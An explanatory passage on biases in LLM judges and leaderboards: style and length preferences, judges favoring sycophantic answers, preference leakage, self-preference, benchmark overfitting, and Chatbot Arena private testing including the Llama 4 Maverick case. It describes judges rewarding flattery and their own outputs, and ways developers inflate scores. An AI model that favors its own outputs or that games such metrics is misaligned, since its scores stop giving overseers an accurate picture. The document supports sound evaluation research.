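Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally rated, an advantage of one standard deviation in length would give the longer answer a 56% chance of winning, while the same advantage in lists would give only 51%. But when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so a count of lists partly measures length, which makes it hard to tell how much voters care about formatting itself.

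Style control moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and xAI's Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. These changes are estimates from existing votes, not experimental results. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning before answering a hard question. This makes the answer longer and more likely to be correct, so style control may also remove the effect of some real quality.

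Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emojis and tone, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each conversation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for tone, emojis and formatting lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. This analysis is also observational, and positive answers may sometimes be better.

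### Where judges and people disagree

A judge's preference for lists is a flaw only if people don't share it, or if it doesn't help them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions and discarded the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then compared these choices with those of four reward models, which score answers numerically for use in training, and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude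 3.7 Sonnet.

Their main measure, miscalibration, is the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority. It averaged 39.4% on these pairs, only somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models were worse than chance.

On structure, however, the reward models mostly agreed with people. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. By this standard, the strong preference for lists was not much of a bias. The reward models' preference for verbose answers was weaker, at 60.1%, but it conflicted with human choices more often. The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

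Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to training data. In 2,500 pairs from the dataset behind all four reward models, when only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet the models favored jargon so strongly that their choices differed from people's on more than half of the test pairs. On average, people mildly disliked the five features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model clearly favored them (+0.36). Training seems to have turned slight tendencies in the data into much stronger preferences, though the researchers did not confirm this by training models on data without those tendencies.

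The researchers tried to repair the reward models with further training. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and still labeled that answer the loser. Training on these examples reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models' preference for lists already matched people's and the new examples taught them to avoid lists too much. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed, so a developer relying on that test would have missed both the original bias and the improvement.

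*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a larger gap between judges and people on formatting. Five judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which produces headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With so few people and pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points, which would nearly close the gap for the judge at 73% but not for the other three.

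People in the earlier experiment liked structured answers much more than Soumik's annotators liked markdown. The questions, the raters and the kind of formatting all differed, so the two results don't directly conflict. But a developer can't assume that a judge's preference for formatting matches that of a particular group of users. Soumik recommends removing differences in formatting before judging. Asking the judge to reason step by step also reduced its preference for formatting, but most of the preference remained.

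### Newer judges punish padding

The latest judges no longer reward every kind of length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven LLM judges on 500 math and science questions, each with two answers meant to be correct, one clearer than the other. It padded one answer in each pair with redundant phrases and told the judges to ignore length. The table shows how often five of the judges picked the clearer answer.

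| Judge | No padding | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored whichever answer had the padding. The judges from 2026 favored the answer without it, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias because the judges were instructed not to let length affect their verdicts. The verdicts may also be reasonable, since the better answer was better because it was clearer, and padding reduces clarity. Either way, a developer could not raise a model's score with these judges by training it to repeat itself.

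Tone had a much larger effect. When the researchers rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. But Arena's voters tended to reward emotional answers. The comparison is loose, since three of the four tones were negative and an angry tone is strange in a solution to a math problem. Still, a model tuned to score well with one group might do worse with the other.

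Added length can still help an answer when it is elaboration instead of filler. Soumik tested answers expanded to nearly three times their original length with more detail but no new facts. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o was the only judge in both experiments, and it was close to neutral in each. The newest judges might penalize elaboration too, but neither experiment tested that.

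*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of model-written answers in seven languages, none of them artificially padded. Ten of the twelve judges favored the longer answer more often than the annotators did. This comparison is probably the best guide to what happens on a leaderboard, where longer answers usually contain extra points and headings rather than repetition. However, most of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and each human preference came from one annotator.

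Length can also make a judge less accurate without consistently biasing its verdicts in one direction. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four recent judges on six datasets, each divided into quarters by answer length. Accuracy generally fell as answers got longer in three datasets but not in the other three, so how far to trust verdicts on long answers depends on the dataset.

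Current models still write at length. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), expert answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320, and only one model wrote less than the experts. Most of the extra text was section headings, background and explanations of undisputed legal points. The benchmark does not show that tuning toward judges caused this style, and the models that wrote more were generally more accurate. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, less than half the length of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

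## What happens when the judge and the training data share a source?

Many developers train a model on answers written by a stronger model, because paying people to write them costs far more. The trained model, called the student, picks up the stronger model's style along with some of its ability. If the stronger model or a closely related one later judges the student, it may rate the student too highly because the answers resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

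The judge and the training data can share a source without anyone intending it. A small team might use GPT-4o to write its training data because it is the best model the team can afford, then choose it as the judge for the same reason. Li and colleagues point out that models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, appear on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all used a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

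Preference leakage differs from test-set contamination, in which a model trains on the benchmark's own questions or answers. Fresh questions prevent contamination but not leakage, because the student's style carries over to any question. Leakage also differs from self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own outputs. Benchmark designers can avoid self-preference by leaving the judge out of the ranking, but excluding its students is harder because most developers don't disclose their training data.

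### Measuring leakage

Li and colleagues describe three ways the generator (the model that writes the training answers) can be related to the judge. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, by being built from it or trained on its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

The main experiment tested the first case. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers. They started from versions of the students with no chat training, so that other models' answers would not already have shaped their style. They then compared the trained students two at a time on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, using the three models that had written the answers as judges.

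For two generators i and j, the preference leakage score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ · [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives the student trained on i's answers. AVG(i, j) is the average of the win rates that the two judges give this student. The score is positive when each judge gives its own student a higher win rate than the other judge does.

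On AlpacaEval, for example, the winner depended on which model was the judge. GPT-4o chose its own Mistral student over Gemini's student 55.1% of the time, while Gemini chose its own student 63.2% of the time and GPT-4o's 36.8%. GPT-4o's student averaged 45.95% across the two judges, and the 55.1% it got from GPT-4o is 19.9% higher than that average. Gemini's student averaged 54.05%, and the 63.2% it got from Gemini is 16.9% higher. The leakage score is the mean of these two increases, 18.4%.

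The table gives leakage scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from a follow-up experiment.

| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
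| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The effect appears in every pair that includes Gemini, but Llama shows it only when paired with Gemini. A score near zero means the two judges agreed on balance, which doesn't prove either was fair. They might have shared a bias toward the same student, or the two students might have written too similarly for style to matter. To check the judges against people, the researchers had three annotators compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favored its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

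Leakage was weaker when the generator and the judge were less closely related. With GPT-4o and Gemini as generators and Mistral models as students, the leakage score was 23.6% when each generator was also the judge. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the generators (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to 2.8% when they were older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The score fell much less, to about 19–22%, when a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral model.

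The evidence from real leaderboards is more limited. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Leakage would produce a difference in this direction, but three models are too few to separate its effect from other differences between the two rankings.

### What the student picks up

The judges did not seem to recognize their students. When asked whether one of their students had written an answer, or which of two answers came from one, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. But a small text classifier correctly identified which of three generators had trained the student in 82.4% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. The students' answers therefore carried a clear trace of the generator, and the judges could respond to it without identifying it.

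Much of that trace came from style and formatting. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. Removing style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Leakage was higher on writing and programming questions and lowest on math, where judging a correct answer depends less on taste.

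The training method mattered even more. The 23.6% score came from students that learned to imitate the generator's answers. With direct preference optimization, in which the generator only picks the better of two existing answers and the student learns from those choices, the score was just 5.2%. Copying a judge's text therefore caused far more leakage than learning from its choices, at least after one round of training on a fixed set of pairs. The experiment didn't test reinforcement learning against a judge, which repeats the process many times.

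Smaller students showed somewhat more leakage. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the generators, the leakage score was 26.8% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% for one with 8 billion. The trend was uneven in the Qwen 2.5 series, which scored 31.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 35.4% at 3 billion and 27.9% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model may learn little beyond features that recur in every answer, such as format, while a larger one also learns the content. They did not test this explanation.

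Developers often mix data from several sources. To imitate this, the researchers replaced part of the generator's data with either human-written answers or answers from a variety of other models, keeping the total at 30,000 examples and varying the generator's share from 10% to 70%. Leakage rose with that share under both kinds of mixing, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a related result for self-preference in Llama models. Fine-tuning on human-written data reduced it most, and data from several models worked only marginally better than data from one.

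A small test with newer models found no consistent leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favored models trained on Claude data, the scores it gave them should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the amount of that data grew. Of 14 comparisons, three moved clearly in that direction, six moved clearly the other way, and five showed no clear change.

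This is weak evidence against leakage, because even the smallest training set had 1,000 examples, all written by Claude. That may have been enough to teach the style, in which case adding more would change little. DeShong and colleagues also had no expert grades, and they call GPT-6.1 Sol an imperfect comparison because its scores were unusual on several measures.

### When is self-preference a bias?

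Preference leakage probably grows out of the same tastes as self-preference, but self-preference is hard to measure. A strong model that picks its own answers may simply be right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge picks its own answer as

P(own answer wins) = logistic(δ + b)

where δ is the true difference in quality and b is the judge's bias toward itself. A high win rate can come from either term. To isolate the bias, they subtract the win rate given by a gold-standard judge, in this case the combined verdict of three models unrelated to the ones tested.

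In one comparison between Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate, Llama gave them 50.0%, and the gold-standard judge gave them 54.5%. Because the gold standard rated Qwen's answers higher than Qwen did, the gap between Qwen's and Llama's figures doesn't show that Qwen favored itself. When Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were compared with each other, the win rate the 8B model gave its own answers differed from the gold standard's by 21.6 points, while the 70B model's differed by only 0.4. However, the gold standard is also made of LLM judges, and it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 answer pairs.

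A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a better one may be confused rather than biased, because a model that gets a math problem wrong will often struggle to grade other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as bias only the degree to which the judge favored its own wrong answer more than the substitute.

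Across 37,448 comparisons, the correction removed all but 10.4% of the measured self-preference. On AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of winning, but only 4.9 points of that exceeded the baseline. Some large models still had a substantial bias, such as Llama 3.3 70B's 23.3 points on MMLU. The method may subtract too much, because a judge that favors a certain style will also favor another model's wrong answer written in that style.

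In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as nearly equal in quality. They measured how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight judges significantly favored themselves, nine significantly favored others, and three did neither. Several of the judges best at telling good answers from bad ones were also strongly biased toward their own.

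The most recent experiment found self-preference in every judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then had each model rank all eight unlabeled answers. It compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cannot explain the difference. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

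A judge's win rate for its own answers can be a misleading measure of its bias. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its answers above only 18.8% of competitors, but that was still higher than the other judges ranked them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of competitors, and the other judges also rated them the best overall. Its measured bias was 0.97 places, close to the maximum possible because the other judges already placed its answers around second. The method therefore tends to understate bias in the strongest models.

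Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding names is not much of a defense. Doctors have not finished grading the answers, so some judges may have been right about their own answers and the other seven wrong. There is also contrary evidence. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent judges and reports that their apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. Together, the experiments support testing the particular judge one plans to use, because neither its general ability nor its own win rate shows how biased it is.

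### Does an unrelated judge solve the problem?

Excluding a judge's own answers does not remove its bias toward models from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models from 2024 and never let a judge score its own text. Judges still gave their own family's answers 6.7 points more support on average than they gave other families' answers. That difference is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0. Familiarity seems to be part of the reason. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to judges, word piece by word piece, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

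The judge needs to come from a different family than both the model being tested and the model that wrote its training data. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, requires only that the judge come from a different vendor than the model being tested. This blocks self-preference but would not have blocked the leakage that Li and colleagues found, since a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers and judged by GPT-4o satisfies the rule. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which compares students trained on different models' outputs, uses a stricter rule that excludes judges from both the student's family and the family that wrote its training data.

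Outsiders can rarely apply the stricter rule with confidence. Few developers say exactly what they trained on, and public datasets often mix answers from many models. Leakage also persisted when one student model generated the training data for another. A judge from a different company may therefore still be related to the model it scores.

Shared training data can also hide a judge's bias. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same set of conversations, the models' self-preference scores were only 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the companies' own chat versions. Models that write alike are less likely to favor their own answers over each other's. But if most models come to share one style, judges from every family might favor it, and switching judges would not reveal the bias.

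Even so, a judge partly related to the generator is much better than the generator itself, since leakage was much lower with an older relative than with the same model. The choice of judge also matters less for some tasks. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, judges from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families used the same detailed rubrics and ranked 11 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. Adjacent models can still swap ranks at correlations that high, and rubrics do not always help. Ansari and colleagues found about the same self-preference with and without one.

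An unrelated judge, or a panel of judges, can still share other biases, such as a preference for long answers. Teams can also keep the related judge and correct its scores. Li and colleagues tested this on pairs with known human preferences, measuring how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored its own side than the other. Estimating the bias on similar examples and subtracting it reduced this gap from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while telling the judge to be impartial had no effect. But the correction requires human labels, which many teams use LLM judges to avoid.

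A cheaper check is to run the benchmark again with a judge from another family. If a student model leads when the judge comes from the same family as its data generator but falls behind under the other judge, leakage is a likely explanation. Human votes are still needed to show which judge is more accurate.

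## When does tuning for a leaderboard become cheating?

A developer who tests many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best score has deliberately selected for a high score, but has not tried to trick the judge. Most of the evidence on cases like this comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote instead of an LLM judge, but the statistics are the same for both.

### Picking the best of 27

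Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model, each with a true rating of 1,300. Each measured rating includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect to publish a rating of about 1,320. A rival with an equally good model and only one attempt can expect 1,300. On Arena's scale, a model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests.

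The first few attempts bring most of the gain. The expected top score is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. More votes reduce the noise and therefore the gain. For evenly matched models, the standard error of an Arena rating is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 identical variants would then gain about 13 points by chance.

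A team that tries 27 training recipes and keeps the one with the best score gets the same boost without any bad intent, perhaps without noticing. New votes on the chosen variant would bring its expected rating back to 1,300, but a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts has no new tests to correct the score.

### Checking one benchmark again and again

Repeated testing can do more damage when each score influences the next attempt, a problem statisticians call adaptive overfitting. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, lists it as a form of contamination that can occur even when the training data contains no test questions.

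In an extreme case, a participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 sets of random guesses to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. The luckiest set will score about 54%, but the participant can score higher by combining all 200. A set that scored above 50% is right slightly more often than wrong, and so is a set that scored below 50% once the participant reverses the answers. After those reversals, a majority vote of the sets on each question will score about 64% on this test and 50% on any new one. Developers do something milder when they keep the changes that raised a score and drop the rest.

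The classic remedy comes from Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, who studied machine-learning competitions like those on the website Kaggle. If an operator reports the score of every submission, the possible error in those scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The Ladder mechanism limits what the operator reveals. Let R be the lowest error rate announced so far, and η a fixed step:

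- If a new submission's error rate is below R − η, the operator rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and announces it as the new R.
- Otherwise, the operator announces the old R again.

If the step is 1 point and the best announced error rate is 30%, a submission with 29.4% errors gets a score of 30%, and one with 28.6% gets 29%. In the guessing example, a step of 5 points would most likely give all 200 sets the same score, so the participant would have no information to combine.

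An error rate cannot fall below zero, so the operator can announce only about 1/η improvements, no matter how many submissions arrive. That limits how much anyone can learn about the secret answers. For k submissions and n test questions, Blum and Hardt prove that a suitable step η keeps the error in the best announced score to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. They also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log k / n).

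*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that causes severe overfitting even under the Ladder when the test set is small, and proposes releasing a score estimated from a random resample of the test data. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the mechanism and improves the error bound from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

Real participants may overfit much less than an attacker could. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a Kaggle photo-quality competition, the resulting leaderboard was very close to Kaggle's own, which had shown little overfitting.

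The Ladder would be hard to use for AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard because it needs an operator who controls the test, and developers can download these benchmarks and run the judge as often as they like. It also wouldn't correct a judge's biases. A model that learns to write the headings a judge prefers will score higher on new prompts too, so the Ladder would count the gain as a real improvement.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

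Arena's visitors write new prompts every day, which should make overfitting harder. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that some companies could still gain an unfair advantage. Much of its team worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

Between January and March 2025, the team collected 5,864 Arena contests and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta had 43. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves, and 14 private models gave no clear answer. Companies could test such variants, see the results privately and publish a score only for the one they released.

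The scores of Meta's private variants are not public, so the team ran its own test. It submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Chance could easily explain the 17-point gap between the identical copies, because both ratings had a margin of error of about 20 points, which normally corresponds to a standard error of about 10. A developer who could publish the higher rating would still benefit from that luck.

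The paper also objects to unequal access to data. A company that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt Arena sends it, so a company whose models appear in more contests collects more examples of what Arena's users ask. The team estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. One month's prompts also help predict the next month's. In Cohere's own data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

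To measure how much such data could help, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and other instruction data made up the rest. GPT-4o compared each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with Llama 3.1 8B's answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
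|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's much-quoted 112% gain is relative. The win rate rose 26.4 points, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The team argues that the gains were specific to Arena-style prompts, since MMLU accuracy fell slightly. But a model could get better at answering open-ended requests without improving on MMLU. No people rated the answers, so the experiment can't separate that kind of progress from learning what GPT-4o rates highly.

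### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena objected that the 112% gain came from a fixed benchmark with an LLM judge, so it didn't show what would happen on Arena. That objection is correct, but it makes the result more relevant to LLM judges. Arena also said that open models had 40.9% of the data, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because the smaller one uses a narrower definition of "open" that excludes open-weight models such as Llama. Arena added that its policy, public since March 2024, let any company test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

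The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing could raise a rating. The paper's simulation found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, though one of its summaries still gives a gain of 100 points from testing ten. Arena's simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, explains the difference. The paper's simulated variants differed in true rating, so much of the gain came from finding a better model, which Arena considers part of what a benchmark is for. Arena simulated identical variants, so any gain came from luck.

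The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are fairly close. An appendix to the paper estimates a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but it uses an upper bound for the expected maximum. Using the exact expected maximum would give about 14 points.

Arena's distinction leaves out bias. A variant's true Arena rating measures what voters prefer, and part of that preference may be for style rather than quality. In an invented example, 27 variants differ independently in quality, in how much their style appeals to voters, and in luck, with standard deviations of 16, 12 and 10 points. Their measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(16² + 12² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the winner is on average about 45 points above the mean. Quality, style and luck each contribute to that lead in proportion to their variance.

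| Part of the rating | Standard deviation | Winner's average gain | Gain left after many fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 16 points | 23 points | 23 points |
| Voters' bias toward style | 12 points | 13 points | 13 points |
| Noise | 10 points | 9 points | 0 points |

Arena is therefore right that selection can find better models and that continued voting corrects for luck. But selection also favors models that appeal to voters' biases, which leaves 13 points of score inflation in this example.

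Arena's rule changes mostly address luck. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of April 30, applies a "preliminary" label to any model that Arena first tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive. If Arena still counts the earlier votes, the new ones only dilute the lucky gain. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of that gain would remain.

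The policy omits the paper's main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score permanently and to strictly limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Companies may still test multiple variants and receive the results privately, along with conversation data to help them improve their models.

The dispute has narrowed but not ended. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta and attributes the 27 variants to "one provider". The paper's conference slides still present the test with identical copies as evidence that choosing which score to publish can raise a model's rating. The scores of the discarded variants would show how much companies gained, but Arena publishes results only for models available to the public.

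### Llama 4 Maverick

Outsiders rarely know what a developer intended. Llama 4 Maverick is a useful case because senior people at Meta later talked about it.

Meta's April 2025 announcement, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, advertised an "experimental chat version" with an Arena rating of 1417. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta released a different one. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The public version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

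Meta did not completely hide the customization. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the model's name on Arena included "Experimental" and that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions. But nothing there indicated that the result did not apply to the model readers could download.

In a podcast interview excerpted by Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank high, and that the released model had no such tuning. He argued that such benchmarks are easy to game and often don't reflect what ordinary people do with Meta's products.

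In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times more bluntly that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

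Together, the two statements make it hard to believe that Maverick's Arena score was an accident. Still, unlike a null model, the experimental version answered people's questions, and they liked the answers. Maverick's drop from second place to 32nd doesn't measure how inflated the score was, because the two versions were different models and some of the experimental one's appeal may have reflected real quality.

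The clearer problem was that Meta promoted one model's score while releasing a different model. Nearly every developer tunes its models toward some measure of human preference, so cheating is better judged by what a developer reports than by what it optimizes. Publishing the best of 27 scores without mentioning the other 26 also misleads readers, even if the developer meant no harm.

Disclosure rules can address this without anyone having to prove intent. Arena now requires a company that launches a model there before its public release to confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one on Arena, and removes the model if it isn't. Publishing the number of variants would also let readers estimate how much luck contributed to a score. For benchmarks with fixed questions, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should report how much of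 the test data appears in their training data. Most don't, and outsiders can't measure the overlap without access to the training data.

### How Arena's problems reach LLM judges

Arena's ratings come from human voters, but they also affect which LLM judges people trust, because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are validated by comparing their rankings with Arena's. If Arena's ranking is wrong, a judge that makes the same mistake looks more accurate than one that avoids it.

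One misplaced model can substantially lower a judge's measured agreement with Arena. Suppose a judge ranks 38 models perfectly, with a public model in 32nd place, but Arena lists a special version of that model in second. The judge's Spearman correlation with Arena would be only 0.90. That drop of 0.10 is larger than the improvement from 0.94 to 0.98 that helped justify AlpacaEval's length correction. Arena now has rules against this kind of mismatch, but a shared preference for style could distort the comparison less visibly.

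Arena-Hard is also vulnerable because its prompts came from Arena's users. A company with a large collection of Arena conversations therefore has training data that closely resembles the test, even if it removes the 500 test prompts.

### Training every model before the test

Another remedy is to give every model the same preparation. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to a model's early training or choosing a data mixture because it improves benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's own questions. But it still makes comparisons unfair when some models have had more of it than others.

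They tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in a model's initial training, c is the point where models start to beat random guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

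The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models no longer had a statistically significant lead. To check the method, they compared the older models with fine-tuned copies of those models and found a similar gap. Further training for both groups closed this gap too.

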